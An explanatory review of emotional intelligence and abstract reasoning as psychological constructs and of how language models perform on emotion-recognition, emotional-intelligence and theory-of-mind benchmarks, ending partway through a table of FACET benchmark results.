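# Emotional intelligence and abstract reasoning: are they missing from AI, and do they hold back general AI?

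## What the two abilities are and why they were called missing

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive emotions, use them in thinking, understand them, and manage them in oneself and others. A nurse who notices that a patient is joking out of fear is using it. Abstract reasoning is the ability to find a rule or relation that does not depend on surface details and apply it to a new case. For example, a child uses it to see that the series 2, 5, 11, 23 continues with 47, because each number is double the one before plus one.

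Researchers have for decades named either emotional intelligence or abstract reasoning as something that machines lack and would need before they could count as general AI, meaning a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Some of the disagreement about these abilities is really about how to define general AI, since researchers define it differently. Both concepts come from the psychology of human differences, as do many of the tests that researchers now give to AI systems.

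### Emotional intelligence as an ability

The psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey proposed the concept of emotional intelligence in 1990, and in 1997 they sorted its skills into four "branches". Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional Intelligence*, illustrated all four with one scene, in which a young man visits a friend who lies unconscious in hospital after a car accident. He perceives emotions when he sees worry in the relatives' faces and notices in himself both fear of his own death and guilty relief at being unharmed. He uses emotions to help thinking when the relatives' anxiety draws his attention away from himself, and his own fear and relief give him the energy to go and talk to them. He understands emotions when he reasons that such shock comes from surprise and sadness together, and asks himself how the family's feelings are likely to change. Finally, he manages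 his own emotions and theirs when he steadies himself by standing back from what he feels, asks the parents how they are holding up, and offers help.

Using emotions is the branch that people find hardest to picture. *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) gives the example of someone who knows that a low mood suits detailed checking and a happy one suits inventive work, and can arrange the day accordingly. The article also breaks down the steps in judging whether a friend is sad, partly so that computer scientists could use the analysis. The friend has a downturned mouth, moves slowly, talks pessimistically and has recently lost a relationship. The person judging translates the expression into an emotion, recalls that loss tends to cause sadness, and checks whether the clues agree, none of which requires feeling sad. The clues do agree, so the best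 guess is that the friend is sad but will probably cheer up in time.

The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) measures emotional intelligence as an ability, using problems that have better and worse answers. One item asks whether frustration, guilt, melancholy or fatigue most often leads to anger when it intensifies and combines with a sense of injustice. The best answer is frustration. Who should decide which answers are best has been disputed from the start. The early answer keys followed the majority of test-takers or a poll of 21 emotion researchers. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the revised test, eight psychologists worked from manuals of published research, discussed their disagreements, and dropped items they could not agree on.

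### Goleman's version and the questionnaires

Most people know the term from Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence*, which started from the early version of Mayer and Salovey's model and added persistence, zeal, self-control and good character in general. Goleman later wrote that emotional intelligence accounted for nearly 90% of the difference between star performers at work and average ones. Mayer and colleagues rejected such figures as misleading and unsupported by research. They thought a realistic correlation between emotional intelligence and a complex life outcome would be about 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

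The broader meaning has its own measures, which are questionnaires. A person reads a statement such as "I understand my emotions well" and marks it true or false. Some psychologists argue that these questionnaires measure something real but different. Pérez, Petrides and Furnham (2005), in *Measuring Trait Emotional Intelligence*, called it trait emotional intelligence, or emotional self-efficacy, and distinguished it from emotional intelligence as an ability. In figures that Mayer and colleagues collected in 2008, scores on one leading trait questionnaire correlated at −0.70 with neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to worry and low mood. That is about as strong, in reverse, as the 0.66 correlation between two ordinary personality questionnaires that were both designed to measure neuroticism. For the MSCEIT, which tests ability, the correlation with neuroticism was −0.08. Mayer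 and Caruso (2025), in *Emotional intelligence and socioemotional attributes*, accept that both kinds of measure are valid for their own purposes, but would drop the name "emotional intelligence" from the questionnaires.

The choice is easier for machines than for people. A chatbot that writes "I am sensitive to the feelings of others" has shown only that it can produce the sentence. Patrick Kyllonen, a psychologist who works on educational testing, reached the same view when the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, was looking for ways to assess AI. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* counted only performance measures as relevant to testing AI.

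### The dispute over whether it is an intelligence

Some psychologists doubt that emotional intelligence exists. Locke (2005), in *Why emotional intelligence is an invalid concept*, argued that it is not a form of intelligence and that people who use the term define it too broadly for it to have an intelligible meaning. Neal Ashkanasy and Catherine Daus replied in *Rumors of the Death of Emotional Intelligence in Organizational Behavior* that the research rests on recent advances in the science of emotion. In 2008, Mayer and colleagues largely agreed that the term had been used too broadly, but attributed this to others who had published mixed lists of virtues under the name. They argued that their own narrow version meets the usual standard for an intelligence. It consists of mental abilities, and its tests have correct answers. Scores on those tests correlate only weakly with most personality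 traits and moderately with verbal intelligence (about 0.35), as expected of a new intelligence, which should overlap somewhat with established ones without duplicating them.

John Antonakis, who studies leadership at the University of Lausanne, agreed in *Emotional Intelligence* (2015) that ability tests are the right approach if any is, but criticized the tests themselves. On his reading of the evidence, MSCEIT scores overlap so heavily with general intelligence and personality that emotional intelligence predicts little or nothing once researchers properly control for both. He thought this was because acting well on emotional knowledge means learning rules such as "if a subordinate is upset about a failure, respond with empathy", and people use general intelligence to learn rules of any kind. He also doubted the answer key, because the experts' scores and those of lay people correlated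 almost perfectly. If ordinary respondents agree with the experts that closely, it is unclear what the experts are expert in, or how the test could identify anyone unusually good.

Mayer and colleagues admitted in 2016 that the four branches do not correspond to four separate abilities in the test data, which fit one to three underlying factors, and that using emotions does not appear as a distinct ability. They now use the branches to classify problems rather than mental abilities. Support for the defenders came from Carolyn MacCann and colleagues, who had given 702 students about eight hours of varied intelligence tests in a 2014 study and found that emotional intelligence fitted in among the other recognised abilities. Results from a sample of 3,000 people who took the 2025 revision of the MSCEIT again supported a four-part structure. Some caution is in order, because Mayer, Salovey and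 Caruso receive royalties from the MSCEIT and several people who wrote the 2025 article worked for the test's publisher.

Reviews of the wider literature are often poor too. In *A meta-synthesis of emotional intelligence research*, Davis and Mahoney (2026) appraised 73 reviews and rated 59 of them low or unacceptable in quality. They did not separate reviews of ability tests from reviews of questionnaires, so their result gives more reason to distrust confident summaries of the field than to doubt the four-branch model.

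Whether emotional intelligence is a separate dimension along which people differ matters less for AI than one might expect. That question is about correlations in human populations, and one can test whether a machine reads a face correctly or calms an angry customer without answering it. But two of Antonakis's objections also apply to AI, arguably with more force. An answer key that follows common opinion is easy to match for a system that has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. He also objected that the tests measure what people know about emotions but not what they do with that knowledge in a live situation. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point in their 2016 article, which lists among its principles that intelligent problem solving does not correspond neatly to intelligent behaviour. A system could therefore score very well on questions about emotions and still handle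 a distressed person badly.

### Abstract reasoning and the hierarchy of abilities

Abstract reasoning has a less troubled history. Psychologists study it mostly under the name of fluid reasoning or fluid intelligence. Russin and Condon's *The Cattell-Horn-Carroll Model of Intelligence* describes this as the ability to use logic in a new situation and to solve new problems by deduction or induction. Raymond Cattell introduced the idea in the early 1940s and contrasted it with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up over time, which is mainly what a vocabulary test measures. Fluid intelligence peaks earlier in life than crystallised intelligence.

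Kyllonen divides tests of fluid reasoning into three main groups. In inductive tests, the test-taker finds a rule from examples in order to continue a series, pick the odd one out or complete a matrix. The best-known matrix test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, uses grids of figures with one cell empty. The test-taker works out what changes along the rows and columns, then chooses the figure that belongs in the gap. Deductive tests involve drawing conclusions from stated premises, and quantitative tests involve working out which operations a problem requires. In all three groups, the specific shapes, words or numbers are not supposed to matter. Someone who understands the rule "double it and add one" can apply it to a pile of bricks as easily as to a row of digits.

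The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the standard map of human abilities, includes fluid reasoning and, more recently, emotional intelligence. It starts from Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists look for patterns in those correlations and arrange the abilities they find in three layers. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Below it are eight to fifteen broad abilities, depending on the author, such as fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, visual-spatial processing and working memory. The bottom layer consists of some 80 narrow skills. John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data for his 1993 survey, which gave the model much of its shape.

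Fluid reasoning is a broad ability that Kyllonen describes as identical or nearly identical to general intelligence. Emotional intelligence was too new a concept for Carroll's survey to include. Its proponents now place it in the middle layer of the hierarchy, alongside fluid reasoning, and Mayer and colleagues put its correlation with other broad abilities at around 0.6 after correcting for measurement error. Kyllonen accepted their case, and in his chapter he proposes using the hierarchy to assess AI, with emotional intelligence and the ability to collaborate and communicate added. He sets aside processing speed and some of the sensory abilities as less informative about a machine.

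In their 2016 article, Mayer and colleagues describe intelligence in general as the capacity for abstract reasoning, and emotional intelligence as that capacity applied to emotions. On this account, the two abilities are not opposites, though popular writing often treats them that way. However, the hierarchy summarises how scores rise and fall together across people, who share a brain design and broadly similar childhoods. Whether scores follow the same pattern across AI systems has to be tested separately.

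### What people said machines lacked

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the real question was "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". In *Affective Computing* (1997), Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that computers would have to recognise and understand emotions, and even have them, to be genuinely intelligent and deal naturally with people. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute reviewed decades of attempts to build abstract reasoning into machines and judged that "no current AI system is anywhere close" to forming abstractions or analogies as people do. François Chollet, then at Google, had already proposed in 2019 a measure of intelligence that rewards efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks.

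These authors made different claims. Minsky asked whether intelligence needs emotions, which is different from asking whether it needs skill in dealing with them. Mitchell described the systems of her day. People who say today that AI cannot become general without emotional intelligence, or without abstract reasoning, usually treat three claims as one: that current systems lack the ability, that general AI requires it, and that its absence is what slows progress.

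Proof that AI systems lack an ability would not show that general AI requires it or that its absence slows progress. A system with no emotional intelligence might still count as general AI under a definition that leaves emotions out. An ability might also be both missing and necessary without being the bottleneck. A bottleneck is a weakness that limits the whole system, so improving other abilities gains little until that weakness is fixed. A car with no engine and no windscreen needs both before anyone would sell it, but only the missing engine explains why it does not move. Test results bear on whether systems lack the ability, while whether general AI requires it depends heavily on the definition of general AI. Evidence on whether its absence slows progress has to come from how abilities improve together and what goes wrong when people use these systems for work.

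### Language models and benchmarks

The AI systems in question are now mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Developers adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well across a huge collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many language models also accept images and sound.

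A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Typically, its developers have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the correct attempts. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. The change matters most for abstract reasoning, because the model can write down a candidate rule, test it against the examples and discard it, rather than having to answer at once. Findings about "AI" from before that date, including Mitchell's, describe a different kind of system.

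Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand questions scored by the percentage a model answers correctly. They often give the same tasks to people for comparison. Scores on many benchmarks have risen so fast that a result means little without the model's name and the date.

A high score can also come from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. The model may then reproduce an answer that it would not have worked out. Psychologists have long known a human version of this problem, which they call teaching to the test. Kyllonen explains that coaching people on the incidental features of one test raises their scores without improving the underlying ability. A mismatch between scores on that test and scores on related ones is a sign of the problem. Researchers can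 check for such a mismatch in language models by writing new items, keeping some items secret, or altering familiar problems so that a memorised answer is wrong.

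## Recognising and explaining what a person feels

To respond well to someone who is upset, a system has to detect that the person is upset and work out why. These tasks correspond to the perceiving and understanding branches of Mayer and Salovey's model. Engineers have worked on them since the 1990s in the field of affective computing, which takes its name from Picard's book. For most of that time they built a separate program for each narrow job, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, but a single language model can now attempt all of these jobs.

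### Emotion in text, voice and face

An emotion recognition system assigns a label to a message, recording, photograph or video. The label can be a category, such as joy or anger, or a position on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how stirred up the person is). Fury and gloom are both unpleasant, but fury is high in arousal and gloom is low. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, distinguish emotion recognition from the simpler task of sentiment analysis, which usually separates only positive, negative and neutral. In their example, someone furious about a delay has expressed negative sentiment, and more specifically anger.

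To train such a system, developers need examples that people have labelled. For EMOTIC, for example, a collection of photographs of people in varied situations, annotators could choose several of 26 emotions for each person. Developers adjust a neural network to match the annotators' labels on some of the photographs, then score it on the rest. Where several labels can apply, the score usually combines precision, the share of the system's labels that the annotators also gave, with recall, the share of the annotators' labels that the system also gave. With a general language model, researchers often skip this training and ask the model to choose from the list of emotions.

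Even a perfect score would mean only that the system agrees with onlookers. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "apparent" emotion because there is often no way to check what the person in the photograph felt. Annotators also disagree with one another and have prejudices. In a 1976 experiment the paper describes, adults who watched identical reactions from infants tended to see anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

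To test language models for gender bias, Herbert and colleagues swapped the gender of the person in 1,000 written descriptions of EMOTIC photographs and had six models label both versions. The total for each emotion hardly changed. Of 155 comparisons between men and women, four were statistically significant at the usual threshold, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. GPT-5-mini showed no significant difference on any emotion. The researchers went on to test ways of removing gender bias, but these totals show little sign of it. Opposite changes on individual descriptions could have cancelled out, however.

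Written language can also mislead. Someone who writes that they just love getting stuck in traffic for hours probably means the opposite. Song and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 judged sentiment and emotional intensity about as well as people did, but had difficulty with sarcasm.

Speech and video add tone and expression. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) tests a two-stage way to use them. Separate models first describe the video and the sound in words. A language model then combines those descriptions with what the person said and names the emotion, without choosing from a fixed list. Text alone scored 54.8%, video alone 55.6% and sound alone 47.2%. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) also reports that open models processing sound and video together did much worse with sound alone, yet tended to follow the voice when a speaker's voice and face conflicted.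 These models recognised common emotions reliably but rare ones poorly.

Scores were still modest in August 2026. On *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% at identifying the emotion that people expressed in a single video. InternVL3 was the best model at comparing two videos, with 54.9%, and Qwen3-Omni was the best at predicting what a video would make its viewers feel, with 60.1%.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) states that automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text has reached human accuracy, but the article it cites for this dates from 2018. According to *AV-EMO-Reasoning*, none of the tested models reached human level at reasoning about emotions in conversations of several turns. Those were fairly small open models, so the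 result is a poor guide to the strongest systems.

### Whether a face shows a feeling

Some psychologists doubt that any amount of training could enable software to read feelings from faces. In a 2019 review cited by Herbert and colleagues, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements alone do not reliably indicate which emotion a person has across everyday situations. People scowl when they concentrate as well as when they are angry, and an angry person may smile.

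*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* tested whether each emotion has its own facial expression, using photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. If each emotion did, actors should produce that expression consistently. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with at least moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the same face differently once they had read the scenario.

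The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analyses the reactions of people in North America, Europe and Japan to 2,185 evocative videos. The average expression a video produced was a very accurate predictor of the average feeling viewers reported. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, though many expressions in Japan were subtler, but individual faces varied a great deal. The two sets of results are compatible because averaging over many viewers removes most of what is peculiar to each of them. The average could therefore be useful for testing a film trailer, but it is less useful for a chatbot that has only one user's face to interpret.

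Part of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as one. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, distinguish how people produce expressions, how accurately observers read the feeling behind them, and how observers respond to an expression's appearance regardless of what the person feels. They add that most research uses posed faces, which have no real feeling behind them for observers to identify. A system scored against annotators' labels has learned how faces appear to observers. That is useful for some purposes, but knowing what a person feels usually also requires knowing the situation.

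### How a feeling follows from a situation

Someone who knows the situation can often name the feeling without seeing a face. Appraisal theory explains this by treating an emotion as the result of how a person judges an event in relation to their goals: whether it helps or harms them, how certain it is, and who caused it. The same election result can therefore delight one voter and dismay another. The theory may also apply to faces. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the proposal that particular judgments directly produce particular facial movements, and that observers first infer the judgments from the face and then name an emotion.

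An item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding shows the reasoning. A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must decide whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Alfonso presumably wants a bearable working day and the departure helps, which rules out sadness and regret. Hope doesn't fit because people hope for things that are still uncertain, and the supervisor has already left. Joy fits when a person gains something good, but here something bad has ended, so the answer is relief. The same reasoning gives different answers when the facts change slightly. If there were only a rumour that the supervisor might leave, Alfonso would feel hope. If Alfonso had made a careless complaint that cost a decent supervisor the job, regret would be more likely.

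Some items on the test have almost no story. One says only that a person reaches a goal through their own actions, which is the pattern for pride. Appraisal is in this respect a case of abstract reasoning, because the rule that people feel relief when something bad ends applies to supervisors, toothaches and exams. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view of emotional intelligence as abstract reasoning applied to emotions. A system trained on text might do well on the test because novels and advice columns are full of events followed by the feelings they caused.

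### Language models on tests of emotional intelligence

Early results were uneven. Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4 the Russian version of the MSCEIT three times, leaving out the parts with pictures. The average person scores 100 on this test, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 on understanding emotions, 103 to 110 on managing them, and only 85 to 88 on using them to help thinking. In the sections on using emotions, 40% of its answers changed between runs. The low score there is hard to interpret because using emotions does not appear as a distinct ability in the human data.

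Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, dealt with contamination by choosing a test whose answer key was not public. The test describes 12 awkward situations at work, and test-takers pick the best and worst of four responses to each. The key is based on ratings by 109 experts, and scores run from −24 to 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, while the 276 human participants, who were applicants for pilot training and likely to be good at such tests, averaged 14.2. Two other chatbots beat the human average, and two matched it. But in one situation all five chatbots missed the best response on every run, although 59% of the people found it. Gemini and the assistant from you.com sometimes rated the same response best on one run and worst on another.

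In a broader comparison in December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model took every test ten times, in a new conversation each time. The tests were the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), its companion on managing emotions (STEM), the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), and two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo).

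| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the likely emotion, or its likely cause | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Pick the two emotions that a longer story describes | Known signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts' judgment | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose the thoughts that would help with one's own emotion at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
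| GECo Management | Decide what to do about another person's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

Across the five tests, the models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 84% each. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 76%, which was still more than one standard deviation above the human average.

The answer keys partly address Antonakis's complaint that such tests reward agreement with common opinion, because only the STEM relies on experts' judgment and the rest derive their answers from theory and research. But common opinion could still help a model a good deal, because individuals make different mistakes, and a system that always gave the most popular human answer could comfortably beat the average person. Consistent with this, the items that people found easy also tended to be easy for the models (a correlation of 0.46).

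Memorised answers could also explain the models' lead, since the items of the STEU, the STEM and GEMOK-Blends are available online. But the items of GECo Regulation are under copyright, and the models led by 30 percentage points on that test, compared with 18 to 26 on the three tests with public items. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of the lead.

The human figures need more care because Schlegel and colleagues took them from the studies that originally validated the tests, whose participants were mostly Australian undergraduates, paid online workers, and students and staff at a university. For the second part of their project, the researchers recruited 467 British and American adults, who took the same tests (in short versions for the STEU and STEM) and averaged 62%. Against that figure, the models' lead falls from 25 points to about 19. The significance tests also count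 the 60 runs on each test as 60 people, although they are repeated attempts by six systems. We can still safely conclude that these models knew more about emotions, as the tests define that knowledge, than an average adult. The comparison does not show how they would fare against good therapists or diplomats.

In the second part, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and the 467 people took both the old and the new ones. Another 434 people compared the scenarios to check that the new ones were not mere paraphrases, and they judged 88% of them not very similar to any original. People scored 62% on the original tests and 63% on the new ones, which Schlegel and colleagues report as equivalent difficulty, but these averages hide large differences between tests. The average score on the STEM rose from 69% to 93%, which made the new version far too easy, while the average on GEMOK-Blends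 fell from 68% to 47%. The new STEU items also had very low internal consistency, a measure of how closely a test's items relate to one another. It was 0.11 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, against 0.41 for the original items. People's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average. ChatGPT-4 could evidently produce many plausible emotional situations, but its items would need the usual testing and removal of weak items before anyone relied on them.

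Models have done less well on other tests. Herbert and colleagues note that people did substantially better than models on EmoBench, a 2024 benchmark that covers both understanding emotions and applying that understanding. GPT-5 and other models more recent than those six have taken a related kind of test about what people believe.

### False beliefs

The item about Alfonso supplies his point of view by stating that the supervisor is unpleasant to work for. Usually an observer has to work out what another person knows and wants, which may differ from what the observer knows and wants. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Their best-known test of it is the false-belief task. A child hears that Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and that someone then moves it. The child is asked where Maxi will look for it. Most children under about four point to where the chocolate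 really is, while older children realise that Maxi will look in the cupboard.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Maxi story and its answer are all over the internet, so a correct answer from a model shows very little. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, therefore had an assistant write 40 new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already replied to Kosinski's early results by altering the stories slightly. In one standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

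Reasoning models pass most of these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. On classic false-belief stories, Grok-3-mini made the only error, on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 also correctly explained every story in a set about lies, jokes, white lies, sarcasm and double bluffs, so it seems to have less trouble with sarcasm than GPT-4 did.

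The researchers then wrote 14 new stories on the pattern of Ullman's alterations, so that no model could have seen them in training. The models handled most of these well, and Claude did clearly better when it reasoned before answering. But the models did badly on stories in which the container is see-through, and on those in which the object lies on top of something instead of inside it, so that a person entering the room would see it at once. Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored zero on all four of these stories, while GPT-5 got half marks on the see-through containers and zero on the rest. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while Adu is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase, where it is in plain view. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

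de Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. They reject the idea that the models are just matching stories to a familiar pattern, since that would not explain the improvement on other tasks. But benchmark scores in the same paper, which they took from earlier work by other researchers, make pattern-matching look likely for these particular errors. On a reworded set of false-belief stories, o1-preview was right about every character who held a false belief, but right about only 36% of those whose belief was true. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, scored 38.5% and 80.5%. It appears that o1-preview expected a false belief whenever a story had the usual shape. The stories with see-through containers and objects in plain view invite exactly this mistake, because their characters can see the truth.

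*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens inside a model that passes. The study examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another, mainly in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. One group of heads, in the middle layers, tracks whether a representation of the world differs from the current world. A later group retrieves the answer. The study also used comparison tasks, including photographs that no longer match the scene and puzzles with no situation or natural language, and found that the mechanisms are general. The model treats a mistaken belief much like an outdated photograph. The paper leaves open whether the model also has mechanisms that deal only with beliefs. If the model relies mostly on general mechanisms, progress in reasoning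 should also improve at least this part of social understanding.

### Acting on what another person believes

People seldom ask outright what someone else believes. They usually need to know it for another purpose, such as predicting what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use what a person believes to predict and judge that person's actions, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. An updated version of the paper includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

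| Model | Aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A model that scores far below 50% is consistently making the same mistake. It judges Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, and gave the same answer when told to think step by step.

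The third question is ambiguous. "Reasonable" could mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the facts, so a model that calls buying the mouldy crisps unreasonable might be defensible. The second question doesn't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 answered it wrongly more than a third of the time. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

Models often contain the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. When the researchers included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging reasonableness. With the same kind of reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on reasonableness.

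Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) explored this further with three small open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, which rose to 63.2% with a reminder. Solved examples improved its predictions about as much, but cut its accuracy at judging reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. They helped less on stories in which beliefs change from scene to scene. No model passed 40% on these stories, though each question had seven or eight possible answers.

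The exact figures may not be reliable. Gu and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on the same stories and recorded 54.6% on reasonableness, about twice what Saxena and colleagues found, so wording or scoring clearly affects the results a great deal. Both teams still found the large gap between recognising what someone knows and predicting what they will do.

Games test the use of beliefs without relying on a story. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player, so a player earned more by anticipating its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did over 150 rounds, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned less. These three models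 improved when the prompt required them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 matched people's earnings.

This looks like the effect of the reminders in the supermarket story, but better insight cannot explain all of it. Gemini and DeepSeek both earned more, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making these models switch more often.

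In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 played opponents that reasoned to different depths, from one that ignored the player's thinking to one that tried to anticipate the player's predictions. It adjusted to each and did better than the human participants. This is surprising, because the same model often fails to predict that Mary will pay for her crisps. One difference is that a game makes it obvious that the opponent's expectations matter. The supermarket story doesn't draw attention to what Mary knows, so the model has to realise without a prompt that the answer depends on it.

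## Responding well to a person's emotions

Schlegel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests leave out most of what it takes to respond well to a person's emotions. Each test item contains the relevant facts, a single question and a few possible answers. Someone who tells a chatbot that their sister has stopped returning their calls provides none of this. The chatbot has to work out what matters in the message, decide whether to ask a question, offer comfort or give advice, find suitable words, and adjust when the person writes back. Several replies could be good, and which is best depends on the person.

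Many people now have conversations like this. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 13% of American adolescents and young adults, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used language models for mental health advice. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites another in which a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support.

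### How researchers score a conversation

Conversations have no single correct reply, so someone has to judge how good each reply is. The simplest method is to have people rate each one, for example from 1 to 5 for compassion. But one person's 4 may be another's 3, and an onlooker may not want what the distressed person wants. Paired comparison avoids the differences in how judges use a scale by showing them two replies to the same message and asking which is better. Comparing many models this way takes many judgments, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Model judges are cheap and fast, but they tend to favour long answers and whichever answer comes first.

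EQ-Bench 3, which Samuel Paech released in 2025, uses a model to judge paired comparisons. In most scenarios the tested model plays a part in a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between partners or tension at work, and must set out what it and the other people think and feel before replying. The judge, by default Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares two models' transcripts on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the model supported or challenged the person as the scene required. It also records how clear each win was, and a program converts the results into one rating per model. Paech explains in the documentation that the program shortens transcripts before they are compared, to reduce the advantage of long answers, and acknowledges that a single judge may be biased.

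Published EQ-Bench 3 scores are little help in judging the current state of the art. LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, which describes a set of 45 scenarios, lists only two models: xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, rated 1586, and Grok 4.1, rated 1585. Such a rating is meaningful only relative to those of other models that the same judge has compared.

### FACET: recognition and conversation in the same models

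*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models that recognise emotions well also respond to them well. Its benchmark, FACET, has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Psychologists designed templates, language models generated candidate items from them, and the psychologists rewrote and filtered those items.

Of these items, 300 have an answer key. For each of them, the model has to name an emotion that someone expresses openly, name one that someone hides, predict how a person will feel, choose the best course in an awkward social situation, or grade a person's risk of suicide on five levels. In the rest, the model writes a reply to a troubled user. A judge compares two models' replies on how well they match the user's mood, show understanding, draw out feelings, help the user cope, and sound natural.

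| Model | Keyed items, Chinese | Keyed items, English | Conversation rating, Chinese | Conversation rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1088 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 | 949 |
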